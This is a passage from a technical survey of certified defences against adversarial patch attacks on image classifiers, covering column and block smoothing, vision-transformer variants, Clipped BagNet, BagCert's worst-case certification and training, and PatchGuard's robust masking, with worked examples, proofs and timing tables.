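Levine and Feizi illustrate the weakness of scattered pixels with an 8-by-8 image and a 3-by-3 patch. Four scattered pixels include at least one attacked pixel 46% of the time. A 2-by-2 block does so only 25% of the time, because neighbouring pixels tend to fall inside or outside the patch together.

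They therefore keep the pixels together, in one of two ways. Block smoothing keeps an $s$-by-$s$ square. Column smoothing keeps a strip $s$ pixels wide that runs from the top of the image to the bottom. A piece that crosses the edge continues on the opposite side, so there are $hw$ possible blocks and $w$ possible columns. The patch can touch at most

$$(m+s-1)^2 \text{ blocks} \qquad\text{or}\qquad m+s-1 \text{ columns.}$$

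The count for blocks is the same as for a small-kernel network with a receptive field $s$ pixels wide and a stride of 1. Levine and Feizi note that Clipped BagNet, which appeared at the same time, resembles their block variant.

Keeping the pixels together also removes the need for random sampling. On MNIST, a collection of 28-pixel-wide images of handwritten digits, the earlier defence worked best when it kept 45 of the 784 pixels. There are about $4 \times 10^{73}$ ways to choose 45 pixels, so it could only sample them. An image has only 28 columns, so the classifier can run on every one, which is why the method is called de-randomised.

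### A 5-pixel patch on a CIFAR-10 image

For CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi obtained their best results with columns 4 pixels wide. Suppose the image's pixel columns are numbered from 0 to 31 and a 5-by-5 patch covers columns 10 to 14. A piece that starts at column $x$ contains columns $x$ to $x+3$, so it overlaps the patch if $x$ is from 7 to 14, which gives eight starting positions. The classifier's answers on the other 24 pieces are the same as on the clean image, whatever the patch contains.

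Each of the eight corrupted answers can move one vote from the correct class to a rival, cutting the lead by two, so the prediction is safe if the correct class leads by more than 16 votes. The table compares this with blocks on the same image.

| Piece kept | Pixels kept | Number of pieces | Pieces the patch can touch | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-by-4 block | 16 | 1,024 | 64 | 6.3% |
| 11-by-11 block | 121 | 1,024 | 225 | 22.0% |
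| 4-pixel column | 128 | 32 | 8 | 25.0% |

A defender who keeps scattered pixels can keep only 11 without exposing more than 25% of the votes to the attacker. Keeping a column exposes the same share of the votes but gives the classifier 128 pixels.

The 11-by-11 block and the column keep similar numbers of pixels and expose similar shares of the votes. Levine and Feizi still found that columns performed better, clearly on MNIST and slightly on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, the classifier was substantially more accurate on columns than on blocks, even where the columns kept slightly fewer pixels. A plausible reason is that a full-height strip cuts across the whole object, while a block may contain only background. Columns also require only 32 runs of the classifier, compared with 1,024 for blocks. However, they are weaker against a wide, flat patch, which touches far more columns than a square patch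 of the same area.

### Training on fragments

Levine and Feizi give the input extra colour channels so that the value for a blanked-out pixel differs from every real colour. If blanked-out pixels were black, the classifier could not tell them from pixels that are black in the original picture. For instance, each channel with value $v$ could have a partner with value $1-v$. The two add up to 1 for a real pixel, so a pair of zeros can only mean that the pixel is missing.

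A classifier trained on whole pictures would do badly on a strip 4 pixels wide, so Levine and Feizi train on ablated images, in which only one column is kept. They pick the column's position at random for each batch and use it for every image in the batch. The patch size matters only after training, when the defender calculates how many columns a patch can touch. The best column width did not depend on the patch size either, so one trained model can defend against patches of many sizes. Training on CIFAR-10 took about 2.5 hours on one graphics card, compared with 15.4 hours on the same type of card for the interval method of Chiang and colleagues.

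Many pieces contain too little to identify anything. If the classifier had to choose a class for each, these pieces would add arbitrary votes, mostly for wrong classes. Levine and Feizi instead count a vote for every class whose score exceeds a threshold $\theta$. A piece may therefore add no votes, which they call abstaining, or several. Allowing several votes is meant for tasks with many classes, where the correct class may often be among the highest-scoring classes without being first.

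The threshold raised certified accuracy on MNIST from 22% to 53% but made almost no difference on CIFAR-10. Levine and Feizi suggest that this is because a column of an MNIST image is often entirely black, while a strip of a CIFAR-10 photograph always contains some information.

### Drawing the pieces at random

Lin, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Robustness Against Adversarial Patch Attacks via Randomized Cropping*, still use randomness. They classify random crops of the image independently and return the majority-vote class. Their certificate also relies on the limited number of pixels that a patch can influence.

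With random crops, the number that overlap the patch is random. Suppose that the defender draws 100 crops and each has a 25% chance of touching the patch, as each column has in the CIFAR-10 example. On average 25 crops touch the patch, but in roughly 1% of such sets more than 35 do. If the defender draws a new set for every prediction, a guarantee must either allow for these cases or hold only with a stated probability. The limit of eight columns always holds. A defender who draws the crops once and reuses them has a fixed selection of pieces, and can count the overlaps for every patch position to get a guarantee that again holds with certainty.

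Estimating votes from a sample has a further disadvantage, which Levine and Feizi explain for randomised smoothing in general. Many such methods estimate only the leading class's share of the votes and assume that all the other votes could belong to a single rival. The leading class must then keep a majority after the attack, whereas with exact counts it only has to stay ahead of the actual runner-up. In the example with 32 columns, suppose the correct class has 22 votes, the runner-up 4, and other classes the remaining 6. The exact count certifies the image because the lead is 18 votes. The majority rule would require more than 24 votes for the correct class, even before any allowance for sampling error. When Levine and Feizi tested a sampled version of column smoothing on CIFAR-10, its certified accuracy was nearly 7 percentage points lower than that of the exact version without the threshold.

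Random crops have an advantage when the patch is turned or stretched, as happens when a camera sees a real sticker at an angle. A square turned by 45 degrees is 41% wider, so it touches more columns. Lin and colleagues report that their method works particularly well under such transformations, and that it improved on the best earlier defences in both certified accuracy and speed. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers*, agree about the transformations but say the method otherwise performs similarly to de-randomised smoothing.

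### Why transformers suit the method

A convolutional network wastes most of its computation on an ablated image because it slides its kernels over the blank area too. It also needs many layers before information from one end of the column can reach the other. Salman and colleagues therefore replaced it with a vision transformer (ViT), which cuts the image into squares, usually 16 pixels wide, and turns each square into a vector called a token. In every layer, self-attention lets each token take in information from all the others.

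Since a ViT works on a set of tokens, it can also work on a subset. Salman and colleagues give every token a code for its position in the image, then remove the tokens whose squares are completely blank. A square partly inside the column stays, but its pixels outside the column are already blank, so keeping it doesn't expose the model to any more of the patch. Removing the blank tokens barely changes the accuracy because the remaining tokens still carry their positions.

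This greatly reduces the computation needed. A 224-pixel image has $14 \times 14 = 196$ tokens. A column 19 pixels wide, the usual choice in these tests, overlaps two columns of tokens at most positions and three at the others, which leaves 28 or 42 tokens. Self-attention compares tokens in pairs, so with 28 tokens its computation falls by a factor of 49. The fully connected layers, which account for most of the computation when there are so few tokens, need a seventh as much. In the tests, smoothing with ViT-S, a small transformer, ran almost 11 times as fast as smoothing with ResNet-50. The larger ViT-B was slightly faster than ResNet-18, which has an eighth as many parameters.

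Salman and colleagues save further time by using only every tenth column, or 23 instead of 224. With a column width $r$ of 19 and a stride $s$ of 10, the formula for the corrupted window, $\lceil (p+r-1)/s \rceil$, gives five columns touched by a 32-pixel patch. (The patch can touch a sixth where the columns wrap around the edge, since 224 is not a multiple of 10.) The share of votes that the patch can change therefore stays about the same. But the number of columns in the formula now rises only once for every 10 pixels added to the patch's width. A 23-pixel patch, which covers half the area, also touches five columns, and the strided ViT-B has the same certified accuracy against both sizes.

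Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Practical Certifiable Patch Defense with Vision Transformer*, changed both the attention and the training. Their model, ECViT, divides the image into side-by-side columns and allows attention only within each column, so one pass can classify several columns at once. With columns 37 pixels wide, a pass handles seven of them, and shifting the division by one pixel at a time covers all 224 positions in 37 passes. Like Salman and colleagues, they skip the blank tokens, so the main difference in computation comes from how they group the columns. The small-receptive-field transformer in *PATCHCURE*, by Xiang and colleagues, also restricts attention.

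ECViT is trained to work with thin strips in three stages. In the first, the network receives about 60% of the image and must reconstruct the whole. In the second, it receives 30% and must reconstruct 60%, and in the third it receives only the final narrow column and must reconstruct 30%. For each token, it predicts a code from a second, already trained network rather than pixels, and it is trained to classify the image at the same time. A last stage fine-tunes the classifier with the restricted attention. Chen and colleagues kept the total at 120 passes through the ImageNet training set, the same as for the models they compared it with, so the gain does not come from longer training.

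*ViP* (Li, Zhang and Xie) gets a similar effect from existing pretraining. It starts with a masked autoencoder, a transformer trained to reconstruct images from which most tokens are missing, and fine-tunes it on columns of the required width. The architecture is still an ordinary ViT, with the blank tokens removed.

Li and colleagues also use the same network to detect attacks, removing only a few tokens at a time and raising an alarm unless all the predictions agree. To recover the correct label, they remove most of the tokens and take a vote. They explain why the area removed for recovery should not be a large square. With a 200-by-200 square removed from a 224-by-224 image, the remaining pixels form a cross, counting the wrap-around, whose arms are 24 pixels wide. A 32-pixel patch touches this cross at 43% of its possible positions, so the correct class would need a lead of more than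 86% of all the votes. If the remaining pixels instead form a 24-pixel-wide column, the patch touches only 25% of the possible columns.

How much the transformer itself contributes is less clear than these results suggest. With 19-pixel columns and patches covering 2% of the image, Salman and colleagues certified 38% of ImageNet images with ViT-B and 28% with a convolutional network of similar size. Chen and colleagues found the opposite order, with 29% for a plain ViT-B and 35% for ResNeXt-101, a convolutional network of about the same size. The two ViT-B figures differ by almost ten points despite the same architecture and column width, so differences in training or pretrained weights probably matter at least as much as the choice between convolution and attention. ECViT-B reached 41% in this setting, a large gain over Chen and colleagues' plain ViT-B but a small one over Salman and colleagues'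 ViT-B. Li and colleagues also say it is unclear why transformers do better here, and attribute much of the result to pretraining.

*Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) classes all these methods as voting-based. It reports that masking-based defences have since overtaken them in certifying the single top prediction. Those defences cover parts of the image in turn, so an ordinary classifier still receives most of the image.

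### The cost of separate passes

Xiang and colleagues timed both approaches on ImageNette, one image at a time. Their version of de-randomised smoothing ran ResNet-50 on 25-pixel-wide columns of 299-pixel-wide images. They also timed each network with the masking step of their own defence, which searches the local outputs for a suspicious region and removes it.

| Network | Time per image | With masking |
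|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, whole image | 11.8 ms | – |
| BagNet-17 | 12.1 ms | 16.6 ms |
| ResNet-50 on 25-pixel columns | 387.9 ms | 404.4 ms |

Classifying the columns separately takes about 32 times as long as running BagNet-17, and masking adds little time by comparison. BagNet-17 is faster because it computes the features shared by overlapping squares once, while separate passes repeat that work for every column. Xiang and colleagues therefore recommend small kernels wherever the two methods protect equally well.

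The factor could have been much larger, as there are 299 columns, but a graphics processor working on a single image has room to process many of them in parallel. Salman and colleagues timed batches of 1,024 ImageNet images, which leave it no such slack:

| Model | Seconds per 1,024 images |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no defence | 0.67 |
| BagNet with masking (Xiang and colleagues) | 3.05 |
| ResNet-50 on 19-pixel columns | 149.5 |
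| ViT-S on 19-pixel columns | 14.0 |
| ViT-B on 19-pixel columns | 31.5 |
| ViT-B on every tenth column | 3.2 |

Here smoothing makes ResNet-50 223 times slower, which is nearly the same as the number of columns in a 224-pixel-wide image. BagNet is also slower relative to ResNet-50 than in the first table. It takes more than four times as long, which is consistent with Brendel and Bethge's batch timings.

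Chen and colleagues measured a similar gain from skipping blank tokens. A plain ViT-B took 137 seconds per 1,024 images, while ECViT-B took between 17 and 41 seconds, depending on the column width. These times are not comparable with those of Salman and colleagues, since smoothing with ResNet-50 took 69 seconds in one set of tests and 149.5 in the other. In Salman and colleagues' tests, removing blank tokens and skipping columns together brought ViT-B to within 5% of the time BagNet needed with masking, although ViT-B still made 23 passes per image.

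## Limiting how much each region can count

A 32-by-32-pixel patch can reach only 36 of BagNet-17's 676 local outputs, but those 36 can decide a plain average because their scores have no upper limit. De-randomised smoothing avoids this problem by having the classifier vote on each piece of the image, with every vote counting the same regardless of the classifier's confidence. A network with small kernels can get similar protection by passing every local score through a function with a fixed minimum and maximum before adding them up. The patch's largest possible effect then depends only on how many outputs it reaches.

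### Clipped BagNet

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *Clipped BagNet*, added such a function to BagNet. As Xiang and colleagues describe it, the defence replaces each local class score $u$ with

$$\tanh(0.05\,u - 1)$$

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped curve that stays between −1 and 1. A raw score of 0 becomes −0.76, a score of 20 becomes 0, and a score of 40 becomes 0.76. After that the curve soon flattens, so raising a score from 100 to 1,000 adds less than 0.001.

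The proof splits the sum of clipped scores into two parts. Let $v_{i,c}$ be the clipped score of class $c$ at position $i$, let $y$ be the correct class, and let $W$ be a corrupted window of $k$ outputs. The lead of $y$ over a rival $c$ is

$$\sum_{i \notin W} (v_{i,y} - v_{i,c}) \;+\; \sum_{i \in W} (v_{i,y} - v_{i,c})$$

The patch cannot change the first sum, $\delta$. In the second sum, an attacker can at worst push the correct class to −1 and the rival to 1 at each corrupted position, which contributes −2. The $k$ corrupted outputs can therefore favour the rival by at most $2k$ in total, so the prediction is safe if $\delta > 2k$. The defender has to check this for every position of the window, against the strongest rival at that position.

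For BagNet-17 and the 32-pixel patch, the 640 unaffected outputs must give the correct class a total lead of more than 72 after clipping, or about 0.11 per output. A lead of 2 raw points at every output is not enough, because clipping reduces it to 0.1 even where the curve is steepest, for a total of 64. A lead of 3 raw points would be enough in the steep part of the curve, but if the rival's raw score is 0 at every output, the correct class needs a raw score of about 4.5.

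In tests by Xiang and colleagues on ImageNette, Clipped BagNet classified 94.9% of clean images correctly, compared with 95.9% for a plain BagNet. It certified 60.9% of the images against patches covering 2% of the pixels. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, it classified 49.5% of clean images correctly and certified only 7.1%. Xiang and colleagues attribute the low certified accuracy to the corrupted scores staying in the sum and to the network's conventional training, which is not designed to produce the large leads that the proof requires.

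### The margin for majority votes

A vote is a local score that can only be 0 or 1. As in the example with columns, a patch that reaches $k$ outputs can take at most $k$ votes from the correct class and add at most $k$ to a rival. If the two have $n_y$ and $n_c$ votes on the clean image, the correct class stays ahead if

$$n_y - n_c > 2k$$

Levine and Feizi refine this to account for ties. Their classifier breaks ties in favour of the class with the lower label number, so a lead of exactly $2k$ is enough against a rival with a higher number. Against a rival with a lower number, the correct class needs a lead of at least $2k + 1$.

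If each of BagNet-17's 676 outputs voted for one class, and an attacker could switch 36 of those votes, the correct class would need a lead of more than 72 votes to guarantee the prediction. With 200 votes for the correct class and 120 for the runner-up, the attacker could at worst make it 164 to 156, and the prediction would stand. If the runner-up had 130 votes, the attacker could make it 164 to 166 and change the prediction.

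Both conditions contain $2k$, but for different reasons. Clipped BagNet's scores span 2, and its condition counts only the lead outside the window. Votes span 1, but Levine and Feizi count the lead over all outputs, including those the patch may change. For scores between $a$ and $b$, the lead outside the window must exceed $k(b-a)$, or the lead over the whole map must exceed $2k(b-a)$. The whole-map condition is easier to check but stricter than necessary, because it allows for the correct class losing votes that it may never have had.

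### BagCert's worst-case map

BagCert, the small-kernel network of Metzen and Yatsura, converts each class's score at each position to 1 if it is zero or higher and to 0 otherwise, then adds up the results. As with Levine and Feizi's threshold, a position may support several classes or none.

To certify an image, Metzen and Yatsura start from the clean map of zeros and ones, $s$. For each corrupted window $W$, they construct the map that would be worst for the correct class $y$:

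$$s^{\text{wc}}_{i,c} = \begin{cases} s_{i,c} & \text{if } i \notin W \\ 1 & \text{if } i \in W \text{ and } c \neq y \\ 0 & \text{if } i \in W \text{ and } c = y \end{cases}$$

A patch can change local scores only inside its window, where the correct class cannot score below 0 and a rival cannot score above 1. The worst-case map uses these limits inside the window and the clean scores elsewhere. The argument requires only that the aggregation never lowers a class's total when its local scores rise. Then no attack in that window can give the correct class a lower total, or a rival a higher total, than the worst-case map does. If the correct class wins on the worst-case map for every window, it wins under every allowed attack.

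For a plain sum, the test becomes simple arithmetic. Let $d_{i,c} = s_{i,y} - s_{i,c}$, which is 1, 0 or −1. On the worst-case map, this difference is −1 at all $|W|$ positions in the window, so the correct class wins if

$$\min_{c \neq y} \sum_{i \notin W} d_{i,c} > |W| \quad \text{for every window } W$$

Metzen and Yatsura call this Condition 3.2. It takes account of position, because it uses the votes actually present outside each window. Their Condition 3.3 is coarser and considers only the total lead and the size of the largest window:

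$$\min_{c \neq y} \sum_{i} d_{i,c} > 2 \max_W |W|$$

The coarse condition implies the position-aware one. The differences inside a window can add up to at most $|W|$, so removing them from a total above $2\max|W|$ leaves more than $\max|W|$, which is at least $|W|$. Metzen and Yatsura point out that Levine and Feizi proposed the coarse condition.

### A lead of 5 against 6

Metzen and Yatsura illustrate the difference with two classes and a patch that can reach three outputs. The correct class leads by a total of 5. The coarse condition requires a lead of more than $2 \times 3 = 6$, so it does not certify the image. The position-aware condition replaces the three reachable outputs with their worst-case values and certifies the image because the correct class still leads by 1.

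These totals imply that the lead was 4 outside the window and 1 inside it. The attacker can turn the 1 into −3, which reduces the total lead by 4. The coarse condition allows for a reduction of 6, which would be possible only if the correct class had led at all three outputs.

Xiang and colleagues give an example with the same totals, in which the votes stand in a row. Writing C for a correct vote and W for a wrong one, the row is

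C C W C C W C C W C C

The correct class leads by eight votes to three. An attacker who could change any three votes would change three correct ones and win six to five. But a patch can change only three neighbouring votes, and any three neighbours in this row include a wrong one. The patch can therefore change at most two correct votes, and the correct class still wins six to five.

The position-aware condition requires the total lead to exceed $|W|$ plus the lead inside the window. With 36 votes in the window, a total lead above 36 is enough if the two classes are tied there. If the correct class leads by 30 inside the window, the total lead must exceed 66. Because the attacker can choose the window, the requirement depends on the window where the correct class has its largest lead. If some window contains 36 votes for the correct class and none for its closest rival, the total lead must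 exceed 72, the same threshold as when position is ignored.

### Checking every position quickly

Metzen and Yatsura's ImageNet network with the smallest receptive field has a 56-by-56 output map, and a 32-pixel patch can affect a 12-by-12 window of it. This window has $45 \times 45 = 2{,}025$ possible positions. Adding up 144 differences at each position, for each of 999 rival classes, would repeat many of the same additions because neighbouring windows overlap.

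Metzen and Yatsura use summed-area tables, a technique from computer graphics that Franklin Crow described in 1984. For each rival, one pass over the map computes $A(p,q)$, the sum of all differences in the first $p$ rows and $q$ columns. The sum over a window that covers rows $p+1$ to $p'$ and columns $q+1$ to $q'$ is then

$$A(p',q') - A(p,q') - A(p',q) + A(p,q)$$

The two subtractions remove the rows above the window and the columns to its left. Both remove the corner where those rows and columns overlap, so the last term adds it back. Each window takes four look-ups, whatever its size. Subtracting the window's sum from the total for the whole map gives the lead outside the window.

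The method works only with rectangular windows, which a rectangular patch produces in an ordinary convolutional network. For irregular patches with very many possible positions, the position-aware check may take too long. The defender can still use the coarse condition, which takes the same time to check for any number of positions once the size of the largest window is known.

Position-aware checking raised BagCert's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 3 percentage points without changing the network or its clean accuracy, and without noticeably slowing certification. On ImageNet, it raised certified accuracy from 18.9% to 22.9% for a network with a 17-pixel receptive field.

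Under the coarse condition, BagCert and block smoothing had almost the same trade-off between clean and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, despite their different architectures and training. Metzen and Yatsura suspect that both methods are close to the best possible result under that condition. If so, the proof limited the results more than the networks did, which is consistent with the gain from changing only the proof.

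Metzen and Yatsura timed the certification of all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images on one graphics card:

| Method | Seconds |
|---|---|
| BagCert, 5-pixel field | 39.0 |
| BagCert, 7-pixel field | 40.6 |
| BagCert, 9-pixel field | 43.2 |
| BagCert, 11-pixel field | 45.9 |
| BagCert, 13-pixel field | 48.5 |
| Block smoothing | 788.0 |
| Column smoothing | 28.0 |

BagCert is 16 to 20 times as fast as block smoothing because it computes all its local outputs in one pass. Column smoothing is even faster on images this small, since it needs only 32 passes through a smaller network. However, column smoothing's certified accuracy falls almost to zero against patches of 24 by 1 or 12 by 2 pixels. A BagCert network with a 7-pixel receptive field certified at least 40% of the images against every 24-pixel rectangle tested.

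### How pessimistic the worst case is

The worst-case map gives the attacker full control of every output in the window, even those whose receptive fields overlap the patch by only one row of pixels. Metzen and Yatsura tested how much of this control a real attack achieves. For each CIFAR-10 image, they used the position-aware condition to find the window and rival class with the smallest remaining lead, then optimised a 5-by-5 patch there for 100 steps.

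The patch usually reversed the scores near the centre of the window but did so much less often near its edge. The effective receptive field probably explains this, because the patch falls only at the margin of the field of an output near the window's edge, where pixels have little influence. Networks with somewhat larger fields also did better under attack than their certified accuracy suggests. With larger fields, a greater share of the outputs in the window have fields that the patch only partly covers, and the proof counts all of these outputs as lost.

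The true robustness lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy under attack. The attack tried only one position and one rival class per image, so a stronger attack might lower the accuracy under attack. Metzen and Yatsura suggest raising the certified accuracy by calculating tighter limits on the scores inside the window, for instance with the interval method of Chiang and colleagues. This would require extra passes through the network, which the simple limits of 0 and 1 avoid.

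### Keeping the correct class among the top few

Some applications show the user several labels, so the defender may only need to prove that the correct one stays on the list. One way is to check each rival class separately and count how many could overtake the correct one. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* points out that this overestimates how many votes the attacker has.

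In one example, 17 pieces of an image cast nine votes for "panda", four for "dog" and four for "cat". A patch reaches three of the pieces, all of which voted for "panda", leaving six, four and four votes that it cannot change. With the three votes it controls, either "dog" or "cat" could reach seven, so checking each rival separately guarantees only that "panda" stays in the top three. But the attacker cannot give the same vote to both rivals. Each needs two more votes to draw level with "panda", and the attacker has three rather than the four required, so at least one rival must stay behind and "panda" stays in the top two.

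The paper's method, CostCert, adds up these costs. Let $a_y$ be the number of votes for the correct class outside the window, and $a_{(1)}, a_{(2)}, \dots$ the corresponding numbers for its rivals, from highest to lowest. The correct class stays among the top $m$ if, for every window,

$$\sum_{j=1}^{m} \max\big(0,\; a_y - a_{(j)}\big) > k$$

When only the first label matters ($m = 1$), this is the same as the position-aware condition for votes, so separate checks certify just as many images. For longer lists, they can certify far fewer. With patches 96 pixels wide, CostCert's certified accuracy reached 57.3% in one setting, while the separate checks of Xiang and colleagues certified no images.

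The saving depends on each piece voting for exactly one class. In BagCert, a corrupted output can support "dog" and "cat" at the same time, so the attacker can raise both scores.

### Training for a large margin

Classifiers are usually trained to rank the correct class first, but a certificate requires that class to win by a wide margin. Metzen and Yatsura therefore derive BagCert's loss, the quantity that training reduces, from the coarse condition. Let $T$ be the smallest total lead of the correct class over any rival. For a window of $\rho$ outputs, the certificate fails if $T \le 2\rho$. A loss could be 1 in that case and 0 otherwise, but the designer would then have to choose one patch size before training.

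They instead average this loss over all window sizes from 0 to a maximum $R$, treating every size as equally likely:

$$L = \frac{1}{R}\int_0^R [\,T \le 2\rho\,]\; d\rho \;=\; 1 - \frac{\min(T,\, 2R)}{2R}$$

The bracket equals 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise, so the integral is the share of window sizes for which the certificate fails. For example, with $R = 256$ and a lead of 200, the certificate holds for windows of fewer than 100 outputs and fails for the remaining 61% of the range.

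The second equality is exact only if $T \ge 0$. If a rival leads, the certificate fails for every size and the integral stays at 1, however large the lead. The formula on the right keeps rising as the rival's lead grows, so minimising it during training tends to reduce that lead.

Removing the constants and dividing by the number of outputs, $n$, leaves the loss that Metzen and Yatsura minimise in practice:

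$$-\min\!\left(\frac{T}{n},\, M\right), \qquad M = \frac{2R}{n}$$

This margin loss rewards a larger average lead until the lead reaches $M$, after which the image has no further effect on training. On CIFAR-10, where $n = 1{,}024$, a margin of 0.5 corresponds to a maximum window of 256 outputs, or 16 by 16. With a 7-pixel receptive field, a 10-by-10 patch affects a window of that size. The network with these settings reached 86% clean accuracy and 60% certified accuracy against 5-by-5 patches. Without retraining, it could also certify some images against 10-by-10 patches. Smaller margins generally gave higher clean accuracy.

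### A gradient for the step function

Gradient descent cannot train BagCert directly, because a function that jumps from 0 to 1 is flat everywhere else. A small change in the weights usually leaves every local score unchanged, so the gradient is zero. Metzen and Yatsura use a technique known as a straight-through gradient. In the forward direction, the network applies the real step and produces zeros and ones. In the backward direction, the training procedure uses the slope of a smooth curve in its place, the logistic sigmoid $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$:

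$$\sigma'(x) = \sigma(x)\,\big(1-\sigma(x)\big)$$

This slope is 0.25 at the threshold and less than 0.01 at a distance of 5, so training mostly adjusts local scores near the threshold. Training also removes the need to tune a voting threshold afterwards, because the network learns to place its scores on the correct side of zero.

Metzen and Yatsura also tried smooth scores in both directions. They trained five CIFAR-10 networks with each of three functions, starting from different random values. All five networks with the step function converged to high accuracy. With the sigmoid, one network came close to this accuracy and four collapsed to the accuracy of random guessing, although more tuning might have prevented the collapses. The softmax function, which makes the class scores at each position add up to 1, trained reliably but gave lower accuracy. Metzen and Yatsura think the fixed total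 is too restrictive for small, ambiguous regions, which should be able to support several classes or none.

Training on ImageNet needed one more term. Without it, tasks with many classes could drive the network towards nearly the same score for every class at every position. A possible reason is that at the start of training, at least one of the 999 rivals will usually be ahead, so making all scores equal raises the smallest lead to zero. To prevent this, Metzen and Yatsura add a one-hot penalty. Let $S_c$ be the share of positions that support class $c$, and $m$ the class with the largest share. The penalty is

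$$\max_{c \neq m} S_c - S_m$$

The penalty is 0 if the two leading classes are tied and falls to −1 if every position supports the same class and no other. It rewards a large lead whether or not the leading class is correct, and the margin loss makes the correct class lead. Metzen and Yatsura weighted the two terms equally on ImageNet and omitted the penalty on CIFAR-10.

### What clipping discards

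Limiting local scores can also cause errors on clean images, because the limit reduces high scores whether the object or a patch produced them. Suppose that 60 of BagNet-17's 676 outputs cover a distinctive part of the object, and each gives the correct class a score of 40 and another class 0. The remaining 616 cover mostly background, and each gives the other class 2 and the correct class 0. The correct class wins by 2,400 to 1,232. If every score above 5 is clipped to 5, the correct class's total falls to 300 and the other class wins.

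Xiang and colleagues measured the loss by clipping the local scores of already trained networks. On ImageNette, clean accuracy changed as follows:

| Range of local scores | ResNet-50 | BagNet-33 | BagNet-17 | BagNet-9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 99.6% | 97.2% | 95.9% | 92.5% |
| 0 to ∞ | 99.5% | 97.1% | 95.5% | 92.5% |
| 0 to 50 | 99.5% | 97.0% | 94.7% | 91.4% |
| 0 to 15 | 99.5% | 95.8% | 92.3% | 85.4% |
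| 0 to 5 | 99.0% | 94.1% | 87.9% | 73.8% |

Setting negative scores to zero barely reduced accuracy. Limiting scores to the range from 0 to 5 lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points, but BagNet-9's by 18.7. Xiang and colleagues explain that a network with a small receptive field makes fewer correct local predictions, so those few need large scores to outweigh the rest. On CIFAR-10, where many small pieces are unrecognisable even to a person, the same limit reduced BagNet-17's accuracy from 85.4% to 64.5%.

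Small receptive fields therefore make the network more dependent on the large scores that clipping removes. A higher limit preserves more clean accuracy but makes the proof harder. With scores from 0 to 50, the unaffected outputs of BagNet-17 would need a lead of more than $36 \times 50 = 1{,}800$ against a 32-pixel patch, compared with 180 for scores from 0 to 5.

Voting discards more information, because it keeps only the winning class at each position. When Xiang and colleagues used votes instead of raw scores in BagNet-17, together with their masking step, clean accuracy on ImageNette fell from 95.0% to 85.8% and certified accuracy against 2% patches from 86.7% to 74.1%. A ResNet-50 that classified image columns separately lost almost no clean accuracy from the same change (92.1% to 91.8%), and its certified accuracy rose from 68.9% to 79.4%. Xiang and colleagues attribute the difference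 to training, since BagNet is trained to make the sum of its scores correct, while the column classifier is trained to classify each column on its own.

Xiang and colleagues report that training BagNet to combine votes or confidences did not work well either. BagCert, however, trains successfully with scores of 0 and 1. The two networks differ in many ways, so the reason is unclear. One difference is that an ordinary vote goes to exactly one class, while a BagCert output can give a score of 1 to several classes or to none. The weaker results of Metzen and Yatsura's softmax networks suggest that this flexibility matters when each output depends on only a few pixels.

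## Finding and masking the corrupted region

Clipping and voting limit every local score, including the high scores that a network with small receptive fields needs to recognise an object. Robust masking, the aggregation rule in PatchGuard, does not cap scores. For each class, it leaves the block of neighbouring outputs with the most evidence out of the sum. Xiang and colleagues describe a dilemma for the attacker. A patch that reaches only a few outputs needs very high scores there to change the prediction, but the rule removes a small block of very high scores.

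### The masking procedure

Robust masking works on each class's map of evidence, in four steps:

1. Set every negative score to zero.
2. Slide a window over each class's map and find the position where the scores inside it add up to the most. The window is as large as the corrupted window, which is 6 by 6 outputs for BagNet-17 and a 32-pixel patch.
3. Divide this sum by the class's total evidence. If the share exceeds a threshold $T$, subtract the window's evidence from the total.
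4. Predict the class with the most evidence left.

Each class has its own window, so the masks for two classes may lie in different places. With the default threshold, $T = 0$, the defence masks the strongest window of every class that has any evidence, even if the image contains no patch, while $T = 1$ turns masking off.

The mask removes only high sums. Without the first step, a patch could give the correct class a score of −1,000 at one position, and the mask would leave that score in place.

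### How much evidence a wrong class can keep

Suppose that the patch can corrupt the window $W$, and consider one wrong class. Let $t$ be its evidence outside $W$, which the patch cannot change. The central lemma of Xiang and colleagues is that after masking, the class has at most

$$\frac{t}{1-T}$$

left, whatever scores the attacker produces inside $W$.

To prove this, let $e$ be the class's evidence inside $W$ under attack, and $e'$ the evidence that the mask removes. The class keeps $s = t + e - e'$. There are four cases:

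- The mask covers exactly $W$. Then $e' = e$, so $s = t$.
- The mask lies entirely outside $W$. The rule picks the window with the largest sum, and $W$ was one of the candidates, so $e' \ge e$ and $s \le t$.
- The mask covers part of $W$. Let $q_1$ be the clean evidence under the mask, $q_2$ the corrupted evidence under it, and $q_3$ the corrupted evidence it misses. The mask's sum is at least that of $W$, so $q_1 + q_2 \ge q_2 + q_3$ and therefore $q_3 \le q_1$. The class keeps $s = t + q_3 - q_1 \le t$.
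- There is no mask because no window's share exceeds $T$. This includes $W$, so $e/(t+e) \le T$, which gives $e \le tT/(1-T)$. The class keeps everything, so $s = t + e \le t/(1-T)$.

None of the four cases allows more than $t/(1-T)$, which proves the lemma. With $T = 0$, a wrong class can keep no more than its clean evidence outside $W$. With $T = 0.5$ it can keep up to twice as much, and with $T = 0.8$ up to five times as much. The proof doesn't rely on a maximum score, so BagNet's high scores can be left unchanged. It does require the mask to be at least as large as the corrupted window, since otherwise $W$ would not be among the candidates.

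### Certifying an image

The correct class can lose evidence twice. The patch can set its scores inside $W$ to zero, and the mask then removes the strongest window from what is left. Xiang and colleagues certify an image by checking every possible position of $W$:

1. For each wrong class, compute the upper limit $t/(1-T)$.
2. For the correct class, set the evidence inside $W$ to zero, apply the masking rule to the rest, and add up what remains. This is the lower limit.
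3. If the upper limit of any wrong class exceeds the lower limit of the correct class, stop without a certificate.

An image is certified if it passes at every position. For BagNet-17 and a 32-pixel patch, the correct class must still win after losing up to 72 of its 676 outputs, half to the patch and half to the mask. Against a 96-pixel patch, which covers 18% of the image, the class can lose up to 392. Xiang and colleagues still certified 50.7% of ImageNette images against patches of this size.

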